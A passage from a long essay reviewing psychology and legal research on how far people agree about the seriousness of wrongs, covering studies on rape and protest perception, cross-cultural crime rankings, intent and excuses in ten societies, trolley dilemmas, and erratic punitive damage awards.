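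Kahan also varied the legal instructions. Some participants got no definition of rape, and others got either the traditional definition or one of several reformed ones. The traditional definition requires force or the threat of force and excuses a reasonable mistake about consent. Most of the definitions made no difference to how many people would convict. Telling participants that sex after a woman says "no" is rape, whatever she meant and whatever the man understood, made them only slightly more likely to favour conviction, a much smaller effect than that of their values.

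This suggests that writing a better rule may not get people to agree on cases. Participants had the definition in front of them, and the word "no" was not in dispute, but many still did not apply the rule as written. Clearer wording might work better for wrongs that provoke less cultural conflict, but it may do little for staff who have to interpret an ambiguous threat typed to a chatbot.

*‘They Saw a Protest’* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012) is the experiment that best isolates the effect of values. Participants all watched the same video of a demonstration. The researchers told half of them that the protesters opposed abortion and were outside a clinic, and the other half that they opposed the military's ban on openly gay soldiers and were outside a recruitment centre. Participants with opposing values who had been told the same thing disagreed sharply about whether the protesters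 had obstructed and threatened pedestrians, and so did participants with the same values who had been told different things.

Since the researchers assigned the causes, differences in upbringing, eyesight or general trust in the police can't explain the second result. Similar people saw obstruction when one cause was at stake but not when the other was. Some of this has an innocent explanation, since someone who believes that anti-abortion protesters often block clinic doors might reasonably interpret a blurry scuffle that way. Either way, two witnesses to the same protest could disagree about whether there was anything to report.

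Later research mostly supports the general idea. Jones (2018), a different Jones from the one in the exchange with Braman, cites studies from 2014 and 2017 in which ideology, training and past experiences with officers affected how people interpreted recorded events. People also remembered body-camera footage differently depending on what else they had been told. Scientific American's *Video evidence and eyewitness accounts* describes 2024 research in which a lawyer's description of a video affected how jurors perceived it. These studies used other materials and asked somewhat different questions, so they support the theory but don't show that the original numbers would replicate.

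Carpenter (2017), in *Patriarchy, Not Hierarchy*, challenges the rape study more directly, arguing that patriarchal attitudes, rather than a general preference for hierarchy, lead people to favour the accused man. The two are hard to separate, because the hierarchy scale in the police-chase study includes an item blaming social problems on the decline of families in which the man works and the woman stays home. If a preference for hierarchy is responsible, police forces and armies may handle these cases badly because they attract people who have it, whereas if the cause is views about women, these institutions could look for those views specifically.

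### What the core can predict

Robinson and colleagues replied that their critics had attacked claims they never made, such as that people agree about every theft, but conceded that their earlier wording must have been careless. They define the core as the cases people agree on, so adding a disputed fact can take a case out of it. If the thief in their scenario had stolen the ashes of the car owner's father instead of a clock radio, agreement would fall, because people differ widely in how much they value a father's ashes.

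Robinson and colleagues also distinguish disputes about what is prohibited from disputes about what can justify a prohibited act. Braman, Kahan and Hoffman opened their article with a man who will miss his best friend's wedding unless he steals a bus ticket from a wealthy passenger. Americans tend to condemn the theft, while Indians tend to give more weight to the duty to a friend. Robinson and colleagues point out that both groups presumably think stealing is wrong and needs a justification, and that they disagree only about whether a wedding is a good enough one.

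This answer works for the bus ticket, because everyone agrees that the man stole it, but not for the Berkowitz case. The absence of consent is part of what makes intercourse rape, so people who disagree about consent disagree about whether the man did what is prohibited. Braman and colleagues use Alicke's research to make the general point that if people's values affect whether they see a choice, a cause or a harm, they can agree completely about what is prohibited and still disagree systematically about who has done it. Robinson and his co-authors gave a different answer about sexual offences: their own second study had found disagreement about date rape. That defends them against the charge of overclaiming, but it also concedes that people who all condemn rape can still disagree about cases like Berkowitz.

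Braman and colleagues accept that the core "definitely measures something on which diverse people agree". They object that a core without disputed facts can't predict or explain who will see a wrong in a real controversy. They are right about that, but many crimes never become controversial. If a stranger knocks a man down and takes his wallet, witnesses with very different politics will probably all call it robbery, and the core predicts that they will rank it alike. How useful such predictions are depends on how many real cases contain a disputed fact, and neither side estimates that in its reply.

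The two camps also accused each other of making claims that no evidence could refute. Jones and Kurzban (2010), in *Intuitions of Punishment*, complain that Braman, Kahan and Hoffman's theory, Punishment Realism, predicts only that people will agree about some things and disagree about others. This is unfair as a criticism of the experiments, which contradicted Kahan and colleagues' prediction that city-dwellers would see the chase differently from other people. Jones and Kurzban say that their theory, by contrast, predicts high agreement about physical harm, theft and deception, but their definition of the core makes that prediction hard to refute.

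Jones and Kurzban's comparison with language helps explain how both camps can be right about variation. Almost every language has a separate word for dogs, but the sound of that word differs enormously between languages. Similarly, Robinson and colleagues think that every group that recognises property condemns taking it without consent, but they allow that cultures differ considerably over what counts as another person's property. Researchers will therefore find much more agreement if they ask about theft in general than if they ask about particular cases, which are what a person deciding whether to intervene has to judge.

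John Darley, a psychologist who had written with Robinson, took a middle position in *Realism on Change in Moral Intuitions* (2010). He argued that people within a culture have well-developed intuitions about which wrongs require punishment, and that these intuitions are difficult but not impossible to change. He advised reformers to persuade the public rather than just have experts rewrite the law, because citizens may stop respecting a criminal code that seriously conflicts with their intuitions. Braman and colleagues disagreed with very little of this. As they read him, people everywhere use similar mental processes to make moral judgments, but what they condemn depends largely on how they were brought up.

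By the end of the exchange, nobody denied that some agreement exists, that it has limits, or that evolution and culture both play a part in moral judgment. The main remaining dispute was about what reformers should do. Robinson and colleagues advised them not to fight core intuitions. For example, they advised against making men liable for rape regardless of whether they realised the woman didn't consent, because the public might see some of those convicted as blameless. Braman and colleagues objected that this question is contested and so falls outside the core. Kahan's experiment gives another reason to doubt the advice, because if jurors mostly follow their own view of the facts however the law defines rape, they will seldom convict a man they think is blameless.

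### Killing a sleeping husband

Suppose a man has beaten his wife for years and has threatened to kill her. One night, after another beating, he falls asleep and she shoots him.

On Robinson's account, people agree about most of the case of a woman who kills her abusive husband in his sleep. They agree that killing is prohibited, that beating one's wife is a serious wrong, and that a person may sometimes kill in self-defence. Most people would probably excuse her if he had been coming at her with a knife. But because he was asleep, they have to weigh her future safety against the life of a man who wasn't attacking anyone at that moment. People weigh these differently, so the case falls outside the core of judgments they share. This account identifies the fact that causes the disagreement, but it doesn't predict who will take which side.

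On Braman, Kahan and Hoffman's account, people may disagree about the facts before they weigh anything. They have to decide whether the husband would really have killed his wife, whether she could have left, and whether she acted out of fear or revenge. The story doesn't settle these questions, so people's values can influence their answers. Someone who admires traditional marriage might think the wife could have gone to her family, while an egalitarian might think she couldn't leave. Braman and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kahan and Braman, which found that values shape how people perceive intent and other facts relevant to liability for homicide.

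*Abused Women who Kill*, a student thesis, also suggests that jurors' attitudes matter a great deal. Its mock trial varied the expert testimony and whether the woman had responded passively or actively to her husband's abuse, but neither had a significant effect on verdicts. Men and women reached different verdicts, but their attitudes to battered women fully accounted for the difference. A juror's attitude could affect her verdict in either of the ways the two accounts describe, by changing what she believes about the marriage or how much weight she gives to the wife's safety.

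Researchers could separate disagreements about the facts from disagreements about justification by first asking jurors what they believe the facts are. If two jurors both believe that the wife couldn't have escaped and that her husband would have killed her within a week, but only one would acquit, they disagree about justification. If they would give the same verdict once they agreed on those facts, their disagreement was about the facts. Real jurors probably disagree in both ways.

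Almost anyone who found the husband's body would call the police, whatever they thought of his wife. Whether people recognize the abuse has more effect on intervention in the months before the shooting, when a friend notices bruises and has to decide whether the husband is dangerous or the marriage is just unhappy. If the friend decides the marriage is just unhappy, she may never consider whether the beatings are serious enough to report.

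## How severity judgments vary across cultures

Most of the people in the studies described so far lived in the United States and had grown up under similar laws, however much they disagreed about a police chase or a shooting. If people in Fiji, Kuwait and Los Angeles also rank wrongs alike, American law can't explain the agreement.

### Crimes in Kuwait, India and the United States

*Comparative Deviance* (Newman, 1976) surveyed opinions of deviant behaviour in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, Yugoslavia and the United States. Jones and colleagues cite the book as evidence that people in different cultures share intuitions of justice, quoting its finding of "general agreement in ranks across all countries". But views of drug-taking, homosexuality and abortion varied a great deal. The strength of people's religious beliefs and whether they came from a town or the countryside accounted for the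 major differences between countries.

Newman also compared public opinion with the law. In the United States and Italy, which had the most lenient laws, people wanted harsher punishments than the law provided. In India, Iran and Indonesia, where the laws were more severe, people were more lenient than the law. Public opinion therefore probably differed less between these countries than their laws did. The survey predates the Iranian revolution, but *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* (Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues, 2021) also found a good deal of agreement between the two countries, though on everyday dilemmas and not on crimes.

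*Seriousness of Crime Cross-Culturally* (Evans and Scott, 1984) looked at religion more closely, comparing Americans with people in the Middle East. According to *What Makes a Crime Serious?* (Akdeniz, 2020), the Kuwaiti participants rated "moral offences" as more serious than the Americans did. These are typically acts such as prostitution, which offend community standards but often have no unwilling victim. Evans and Scott attributed the difference to religious fundamentalism, not to Islam as such or to Kuwaiti culture. If they were right, fundamentalists and less strict believers within Kuwait could disagree about prostitution much as Kuwaitis and Americans do, and the gap between the two countries would partly reflect how many fundamentalists live in each.

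*Cross Cultural Perceptions of Offense Severity* (Skovron, Scott and Rao, 1987) added India and asked about 37 offences. Indians and Americans rated them similarly, but Kuwaitis differed considerably from both, mostly because of the morals offences. People in all three countries largely agreed about violent, property and white-collar crimes.

Removing a few offences can make a surprisingly large difference. Imagine two countries that rank ten offences. They put eight ordinary crimes in exactly the same order, but one country ranks two morals offences below all eight and the other ranks them above. The usual rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If *d* is the difference between an offence's two ranks and *n* is the number of offences, the formula is

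correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The two rankings differ by two places for each ordinary crime and by eight for each morals offence, so the squared differences add up to 8 × 4 + 2 × 64 = 160. The correlation is 1 − 960/990, or about 0.03. Without the two morals offences it would be 1. Skovron and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence of agreement about ordinary crimes, but someone wondering whether to report a neighbour for adultery also needs to know how much people agree about morals offences.

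Participants in the three countries agreed even more closely about punishments. They judged the severity of 17 penalties, some unfamiliar to Americans and Indians, and the rank correlations between countries were at least 0.98. But they might not punish the same people equally. For example, *Cultural Individualism–Collectivism and Third‐Party Punishment and Compensation* (Ye and Wang, 2025) found that Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to punish offenders and to compensate victims.

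People can also have different reasons for agreeing on how serious an offence is. Akdeniz asked students at a private university in Istanbul to rate offences for seriousness, harmfulness and wrongfulness. In earlier studies in the United States, Ireland and Belgium, wrongfulness had generally predicted seriousness better than harmfulness did. Among the Turkish students, harmfulness predicted seriousness as well as wrongfulness did when Akdeniz compared offences, and better than wrongfulness did for many individual offences. If this difference is real, Turks and Belgians might agree about a typical burglary but disagree about one in which the burglar breaks in and finds nothing to take. The students also agreed much more about the offences they considered serious than about the others.

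### Accidents and excuses in ten societies

Americans usually blame someone less for an accident than for doing the same thing on purpose. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) studied ten societies to test whether people everywhere do this. Eight were small communities of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia, the Tsimane of Bolivia, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Martu of Australia, the Karo Batak of Indonesia, the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea, and the people of Yasawa in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

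The 322 participants each heard four short stories, drawn from four kinds of wrong: hitting someone, poisoning a village well, taking another person's bag, and eating a forbidden food. In some versions the character acted on purpose, and in others by accident, such as by mistaking the bag for their own. Two other versions didn't state the intention but gave the character a reason to do it (the bag held expensive things) or a reason not to (it held nothing of value). On five-point scales, participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment or reward it deserved, and what others would think of the character. The three ratings were closely correlated.

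Learning of a motive affected people's judgments about as much as learning that the act was deliberate, so the researchers combined the two as "high intent" and compared them with the other two versions. Across all ten societies, the odds of a judgment one point more severe were about 5 times as high with high intent. They were 20 times as high for theft, 7 times for poisoning and only 1.5 times for forbidden food. Intent probably matters so much for theft because many people think someone who picks up the wrong bag by mistake hasn't stolen anything.

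Intent affected judgments most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa. Societies differed most in how much intent mattered for theft, and least for food. This surprised the researchers, who might have expected food to show the most variation because Western studies had suggested that intent matters less for food taboos than for harm. But if intent barely matters for food anywhere, societies have little room to differ.

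The Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans gave intent little or no weight in some of the most harmful cases, such as poisoning the well. Barrett told Scientific American, in *But Did They Do It on Purpose?*, that people in many of the non-industrial societies accepted that the poisoning was accidental but thought everyone has a responsibility to be vigilant when so much is at stake. The act was so bad that it got the worst rating whether or not it was deliberate. The severity of the act can't explain the Yasawans' answers, which were mild for every story.

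Societies also differed in how harshly they judged the stories overall. The article's statistical model implies that the odds of a more severe judgment are nearly eight times as high in a society one standard deviation above average in harshness as in a society one standard deviation below. This difference is larger than the average effect of intent. Some of it may reflect how people use a five-point scale, but it is a reason not to assume absolute agreement. *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization*, which includes data from 6,665 people at 41 universities, suggests that harshness also varies among larger countries and tends to be greater where incomes are more unequal.

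The societies only partly agreed on the order of the four wrongs. In the model, society-specific variation in severity between wrongs was about three quarters as large as the variation common to all the societies. The food stories must account for some of this, because each society had its own forbidden food. People in Los Angeles were more or less neutral about a character who ate dog meat, while the Hadza thought it was bad for a character to eat snake.

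In a second set of stories, the character always hit someone on purpose but had a possible excuse.

| Excuse | Story | Effect on judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | The other person was attacking him | Strong almost everywhere; Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa praised him |
| Necessity | He had to get to a bucket to put out a fire | Strong almost everywhere; Storozhnitsa praised him |
| Insanity | He had a history of mental illness | Strong in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, none on Yasawa |
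| Mistake of fact | He thought he was breaking up a fight, but the others were playing | Strong in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, none on Yasawa |
| Different moral beliefs | He believed that hitting a weak person toughens him up | None in any society |

Societies agreed much more about excuses than about intent. The odds of a more severe judgment were 25 times higher for the other stories than for those involving self-defence or necessity. Barrett and colleagues also found that societies ranked the excuses in much the same order. They concluded that people everywhere give some weight to why a person acted, but that how much weight they give it, and for which wrongs, depends on the society.

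The mistaken peacemaker is the most relevant case for intervention, because he is a third party who steps in to stop a fight that isn't real. People in Los Angeles largely excuse him, while people on Yasawa judge him about as harshly as someone who hits another person for no good reason. A witness on Yasawa could therefore have more reason to hold back than one in Los Angeles, even if both are equally opposed to fighting and equally sure that the fight is real, because people on Yasawa would not excuse an honest mistake.

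### Why intent matters more in some places

In 1933, an ethnographer reported that among the Nivkh, hunter-gatherers in eastern Siberia, every killing, intentional or not, called for vengeance by the victim's clan. In *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, Curtin, Barrett and colleagues found from a large archive of ethnographies that such rules, known as strict liability, have been common around the world. They think how much a society relies on intent depends on how far kinship organises people's lives, and propose three reasons.

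There are three possible explanations for why people in societies with strong kin ties give less weight to intentions when judging a wrong. The first is that working out what others are thinking takes effort, which is more worthwhile for someone who has to choose friends and business partners from among strangers than for someone whose partners are mostly relatives with known obligations. The second is that judging people by outcomes may help to keep the peace in groups that people can't easily leave. The third is that strong kin ties may widen the gap between how people judge relatives and outsiders, to the point where a distant stranger's intentions don't matter at all.

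Curtin and colleagues added measures of kinship to the data from the ten societies and found that kinship explained a substantial part of the variation in how much people relied on intent. But ten societies are very few for testing such a theory, and those with weak kinship differ from the others in many ways. For example, Barrett and colleagues had suggested that intent might matter more in large societies because strangers there settle disputes in court, using explicit standards of evidence. Los Angeles has both weak kinship and many courts, so its results could fit either explanation.

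Comparing groups within one country avoids some of these problems. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes an experiment by McNamara and colleagues with indigenous Fijians on Yasawa, Fijians of Indian descent, and North Americans. The indigenous Fijians judged accidental harms more harshly than the other two groups did. In parts of the Pacific, including this region, people consider it improper to speculate about what others are thinking. But when the experimenters drew attention to the character's thoughts, the indigenous Fijians' judgments changed the most. They evidently can consider intentions, but may not do so unless prompted. So some of the difference between cultures might disappear if everyone were explicitly asked the same question about what the person meant to do.

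### Three dilemmas in 42 countries

Some interventions harm one person to protect others. Philosophers study such choices using the trolley problem, in which a runaway railway car is about to kill five people. In the Switch version, a man can divert the car onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, so the car will stop only if it hits the one person on the side track. In Footbridge, the man can stop the car only by pushing a large person off a bridge into its path.

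For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 website visitors what the man should do in each of the three dilemmas. On average across countries, 81 percent said he should sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge. Approval followed this order in all 42 countries.

Like the crime surveys, this finding compares averages. If 81 percent approve in Switch and 51 percent in Footbridge, at least 30 percent must approve of diverting the car but not of pushing. The other 70 percent could give the same answer to both, either because they would always sacrifice one person or because they never would. So the order of the averages is the same in all these countries, but most people in an average country might see no difference between the two cases.

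The level of approval varied considerably between countries, with Americans much more willing to sacrifice someone than people in China or Japan. This comparison exaggerates the difference between East and West, because the United States was among the most willing Western countries, while China and Japan were among the least willing in Asia. Average approval for the push in Footbridge was close to half, so a majority vote would presumably allow it in some countries and forbid it in others, even though all of them rank Footbridge last.

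Awad and colleagues explain countries' levels of approval by relational mobility, meaning how easily people can make new friends and partners. Earlier experiments had found that people trust someone less for endorsing the sacrifice. Losing trust is a greater risk where friendships are hard to replace, so people there may avoid endorsing the sacrifice or even thinking it acceptable. Across 23 countries with data, relational mobility correlated with approval at 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge, and the association held after controlling for individualism, wealth and religiosity. It came mostly from Asian countries, where the correlations reached 0.95 but appear to be based on only six countries.

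*Small-scale utilitarianism* complicates this explanation. It reports high acceptance of sacrifice among horticulturalists in Nicaragua, although people in small-scale societies mostly deal with others they know well and would find hard to replace. The participants weren't recruited through a viral website, so the study also suggests that acceptance isn't limited to people who are online.

Awad and colleagues think the shared order probably comes from basic features of human thought rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, a 2025 article, accepts that the order is universal and cites a 45-country study with broadly consistent results, but objects that they offer no evidence for this explanation. The objection is fair, because cultures could also have learned separately to be wary of people who push others off bridges.

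### Mass atrocities

The International Criminal Court can only try cases that are grave enough, and its prosecutor must consider gravity before opening an investigation. The court therefore needs a threshold for intervention that people in very different countries will accept. Its founding treaty doesn't define gravity, but the prosecutor's office assesses it by the scale, nature and impact of the crimes and how they were committed.

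*The Meaning of Gravity at the International Criminal Court* (Ford, 2018) tested whether the public agrees with this definition. Participants read two to four versions of an atrocity that differed in a single fact. In one set, soldiers beat 100 peaceful protesters, and the injuries were either cuts and bruises, injuries that needed hospital treatment, or permanent disability, depending on the version. Participants scored each version against a reference case worth 100 points, in which soldiers deliberately shoot ten unarmed villagers. Ford counted how many people gave the worse version a higher score. The extent of the harm and the type of crime were strong indicators of gravity, while the number of indirect victims and the duration of the crimes were weak ones.

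This method measures how much people agree on the order of severity, not on how severe each wrong is, and Ford notes that individuals have different baselines. The prosecutor could therefore use the survey to decide which of two situations is graver, but not whether either is grave enough to investigate.

All 331 participants also lived in the United States. Ford had split the survey into three parts because the full set of 19 questions proved too difficult, so only about 100 people answered each question. Two thirds were women, nearly half had a college degree, and 70 percent knew little or nothing about the court. Ford says researchers need to repeat the survey in other cultures. People who have lived through a civil war might well care more than Americans do about how long an atrocity lasted.

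### Whom researchers asked, and about what

Studies that include many countries often sample similar kinds of people in each. Of the visitors to Awad and colleagues' website who described themselves, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were under 32 and 73 percent had been to college. A young engineer in Seoul may have more in common with one in São Paulo than with a Korean farmer, so such samples could overstate agreement between countries.

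Samples can also make cultures look more different than they are. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, a 2025 study, had 273 Americans and 301 Chinese people rate 24 moral violations. The Americans averaged 44 years old and the Chinese participants 28, so a difference between the two groups might reflect age as much as culture.

Barrett and colleagues went to places that online surveys seldom reach, but their samples were small. About 32 people in each society judged four stories each, so only about 16 people per society judged a high-intent theft, for example. If their answers don't differ significantly from the answers about a low-intent theft, intent may still affect judgments there, but too little for such a small sample to detect reliably.

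Sperber (2016), in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, doubts that the ten societies' answers are comparable. Words such as "bad" and "punish" may not mean quite the same thing in every language. The Yasawans' answers were near the middle of the scale for every story, perhaps because they thought this was the proper way to answer. The theft story was also about strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know each other. According to other research, they mind theft from tourist resorts less than theft from fellow villagers.

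Barrett replied that experienced ethnographers had helped design the stories and checked the translations by having them translated back. He also pointed out that people who called an act bad generally wanted it punished, which they wouldn't if they meant "bad" as in "bad tuna". And the Yasawans excused self-defence and necessity, so they weren't giving the same answer to everything. But Barrett accepted that some or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories. The anthropologist Thom Scott-Phillips asked what then justified the article's confident claim that moral judgments themselves vary.

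Misunderstandings are more likely to make countries look different than to make them look alike. If people in each country misread a story in their own way, their answers should diverge, so translation errors can't easily explain why countries would rank cases in the same order. A translator could still create agreement by using "steal" where the original has "take", because "steal" already condemns the act. That seems less likely for the trolley problem, which the website illustrated with pictures.

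The choice of wrongs is a more serious problem for claims of universality. Awad and colleagues used three dilemmas that people in many countries had ranked in the same order in earlier studies. Their much larger sample strengthens that finding but doesn't extend it to other dilemmas. The World Values Survey asks about a wider range of conduct. Its latest wave covers 19 moral issues in 55 countries, according to *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), which uses the survey to test AI models. The issues include stealing property, accepting bribes and cheating on taxes, but also divorce, abortion and homosexuality.

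*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) charts moral ratings by country. Ratings in the United States and the Czech Republic range very widely, while those in several Middle Eastern and South Asian countries are stricter on average. If the same people were asked only about stealing and bribery, their countries would probably look much more alike than if they were asked only about abortion and homosexuality.

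## How scales, wording and comparisons change severity judgments

Researchers in the studies described so far asked participants for ranks, ratings, sentences or yes-or-no answers. One person can give quite different answers about the same wrong when the question changes. Courts get inconsistent answers too. In the 1990s, an Alabama jury ordered BMW to pay $4 million in punitive damages (money beyond compensation, to punish a wrongdoer) for selling a man a repainted car as new. According to Harvard Law School, another jury awarded no punitive damages in an identical case before the same judge.

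Changing a question can shift everyone's answers in the same direction or make them differ more. A shared shift can change whether people intervene, even if they disagree no more than before. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo's ratings of each of the five wrongs are 20 points apart, as in the earlier example, and all three call the police about any wrong they rate at 60 or above. If a milder description lowers every rating by 10 points, the standard deviation stays at about 16, but each person reports one fewer wrong, and Ada no longer reports any.

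### Outrage on three scales

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, tested why punitive awards vary so much. They recruited 899 people eligible for jury service in Travis County, Texas. Each read ten short accounts of a customer suing a company over an injury and was told to assume that the company already owed $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and a second rated how severely the company deserved punishment, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group named a dollar amount of punitive damages. The researchers varied the size of the company and, in four of the stories, the severity of the injury, which made 28 versions.

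The participants never met, so the researchers simulated juries. For each of the 28 cases, a computer picked 12 people's answers at random and took the median, or middle value, as the verdict. It then produced a second set of verdicts in the same way, with a new jury for each case. If juries agree, the two sets should correlate closely. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997), a less technical account of the experiment, reports how closely they correlated.

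| Scale | Correlation between juries of 12 | Correlation between juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Simulated juries that used the rating scales mostly agreed with each other, but those that chose dollar amounts did not. In the case with the highest punishment ratings, 95 percent of the juries awarded between $500,000 and $15 million.

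Some of the agreement on ratings comes from pooling 12 people's answers, so "shared outrage" describes juries better than individual jurors. Working backwards from the pooled answers with the Spearman-Brown formula gives a correlation between two individuals of about 0.4 for punishment ratings and roughly 0.1 for dollar amounts. These figures are approximate because the formula is for averages and the researchers used medians.

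Men and women ranked the cases almost identically, but women rated the companies' behaviour about half a point more outrageous and wanted about a third of a point more punishment. These gaps are small, but they are the same kind as the one between Ada and Ben.

### Why dollar amounts scatter

Kahneman and his co-authors compare the dollar task to laboratory experiments in which people assign numbers to the loudness of sounds. The experimenter usually plays a reference sound, called a modulus, and tells listeners to give it a set number, such as 5. Without a modulus, each listener picks a private reference. One listener might give two sounds the numbers 10 and 25, while another gives them 200 and 500. Both judge the second sound to be two and a half times as loud as the first, even though one listener's numbers are 20 times the other's.

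A dollar scale has a zero but no top and no reference point, so jurors must choose their own. Suppose one juror would award $100,000 for a careless injury and $250,000 for a worse one, while another would award $2 million and $5 million. If the first juror hears the worse case and the second hears the milder one, the milder wrong gets eight times the award, even though both jurors agree on which wrong is worse. This reversal can only happen when different people judge different cases, as they do in courts and did in the simulation.

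A scale from "no punishment" to "extremely severe punishment" reduces the scatter in answers because both ends are labelled, but it may also hide some disagreement. Two people who both choose 5 could have very different penalties in mind, and the scatter in dollar answers may partly reflect such differences.

Not all of the variation in dollar awards was arbitrary. Company size had no significant effect on outrage or punishment ratings, but the average award nearly doubled, from about $526,000 against medium-sized companies to about $1,010,000 against large ones. Participants presumably thought that a large company would barely notice a small penalty. Worse injuries raised the average award from about $728,000 to $1,171,000 and slightly raised punishment ratings, but they did not affect outrage. So even on similar scales, people can judge the same case differently when asked how bad the behaviour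 was than when asked how much punishment it deserves.

If missing reference points cause the scatter, supplying some should reduce it. In an experiment by Michael Saks and colleagues, cited by Sunstein and colleagues, telling mock jurors the average award for an injury, or giving them examples of past awards, greatly reduced the variation in their awards for pain and suffering. Sunstein and colleagues also converted their own juries' punishment ratings into dollars, using a formula based on the whole sample's answers. In the typical case, the dollar juries' awards were more than twice as far from the sample's median award as the converted ratings were. But the formula imposes one exchange rate on everyone, much as a jurisdiction does when it fixes its anchor penalties, so this result doesn't show that people agree about dollars.

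The experiment was limited in that participants read brief summaries, heard no lawyers, and judged only cases about injuries to customers. The researchers warn that people might agree less about other wrongs, such as racial discrimination. Exxon, which was facing a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, paid for the study. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found that real punitive awards are fairly predictable on a logarithmic scale, where going from $100,000 to $1 million counts as much as going from $1 million to $10 million. Sunstein and colleagues accept this finding but reply that defendants pay in dollars.

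People deciding whether to intervene often have to use a scale without a reference point, though they seldom have to name a sum of money as mock jurors do. A manager who tells staff to report "serious" threats leaves each of them to decide what counts as serious. Examples of threats just above and just below the reporting threshold would probably help, as examples of past awards helped Saks's mock jurors.

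### When the jury deliberates

Real jurors talk to each other before deciding, which can raise their awards. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) compared what mock jurors wanted individually with the verdicts they reached together. Juries tended to award more than the median amount their members had favoured beforehand, and some awarded more than any member had proposed. The researchers call this a severity shift and attribute it to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one.

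When juries rated the severity of punishment instead of choosing a dollar amount, deliberation made them harsher in cases their members already considered serious and more lenient in the others. Two juries could therefore end up further apart on a case near the middle of the scale, if one started slightly above the midpoint and the other slightly below.

When mock juries set awards in dollars, deliberation made the awards larger and less predictable. Juries that discussed the same case sometimes reached awards that differed by a factor of 100 or more. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson's review of a book on this research, lists larger and more variable awards after deliberation among the main findings. One likely reason is that a jury's award depends heavily on the highest amounts its members propose. Because the dollar scale has no upper limit, these amounts vary more from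 jury to jury than the median proposal does.

A team deciding together whether to report someone could become more or less willing to do so than its members were individually, depending on how serious they initially thought the case was. Its decision may therefore be a poor guide to what the typical member would have done alone.

### A case alone and beside another

Participants in the 1998 experiment judged their first case before seeing the other nine. They tended to rate a case near the middle of the scale when they judged it alone. When they could compare it with others, serious cases seemed more serious and mild ones milder.

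Comparing a case with a different kind of wrong can have a larger effect. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001), 1,035 people from one Texas county judged cases of physical injury and financial harm. In one pair of cases, a child was hospitalized after a childproof safety cap failed, and a company sold repainted cars as new. Some participants judged the injury first, while others judged it after the financial case and were explicitly told to compare the two.

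People awarded a median of $1 million in the injury cases when they judged those cases alone and $2.25 million when they compared them with financial cases. Awards for the financial cases did not change significantly. The order of the cases alone can't explain the increase, since some participants judged the financial cases second. Ratings of deserved punishment followed a similar pattern, so the effect doesn't depend on the difficulty of judging in dollars.

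Sunstein and colleagues attribute this to what they call category-bound thinking. People call an eagle large and a cabin small because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. Similarly, someone who reads about a fraud compares it with other frauds and may be as outraged by a bad one as by a serious injury. The person notices the difference between losing money and ending up in hospital only when the two cases are side by side. In the researchers' example, a dinner guest pushes his plate away in disgust and mutters an insult about the hostess. The other guests might feel more indignant about him than about an official whose misconduct does far more harm, although they would all agree on reflection that the official's misconduct is worse.

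This limits what we can infer from evidence that people rank wrongs alike. Robinson and Kurzban's participants could compare their 24 cards side by side, but a witness usually sees only one wrong. She may agree with the shared ranking when she sees the whole list, but react as strongly to a bad case of a minor wrong as to an ordinary case of a serious one. Her decision to intervene could then conflict with that ranking.

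Sunstein and colleagues think people generally judge better when they take a wider view. That seems right in this experiment, because most people would want a case about an injured child to count for more than one about a repainted car. But whoever selects the comparison can influence the result. The researchers reject showing juries cases from other categories partly because lawyers could choose cases that push awards up or down.

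Comparisons increase disagreement when people have different ones in mind. A reviewer who has just read a series of insults will probably judge a vague threat differently from a colleague who has just read about a kidnapping. A shared comparison shifts most people's judgments in the same direction, so it doesn't necessarily make them disagree more.

### When clear cases become rare

People who judge many cases in a row also adjust to how common serious ones are. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 percent to 6 percent, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not. The judgments of a group whose mix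 of dots stayed the same did not change.

The effect persisted even when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told students to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common instead, students counted fewer of the ambiguous ones as blue. In another experiment, as threatening faces became rare, students began to see neutral faces as threatening.

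The experiment closest to a severity judgment was about research ethics. The researchers wrote short proposals for studies on volunteers and sorted them into ethical, ambiguous and unethical ones, based on 361 Americans' ratings of whether scientists should be able to carry them out. In one ethical proposal, participants would list cities they wanted to visit. In an ambiguous one, they would receive a plant that causes itching and be told it was a remedy for itching. In an unethical one, they would lick a frozen piece of human faeces.

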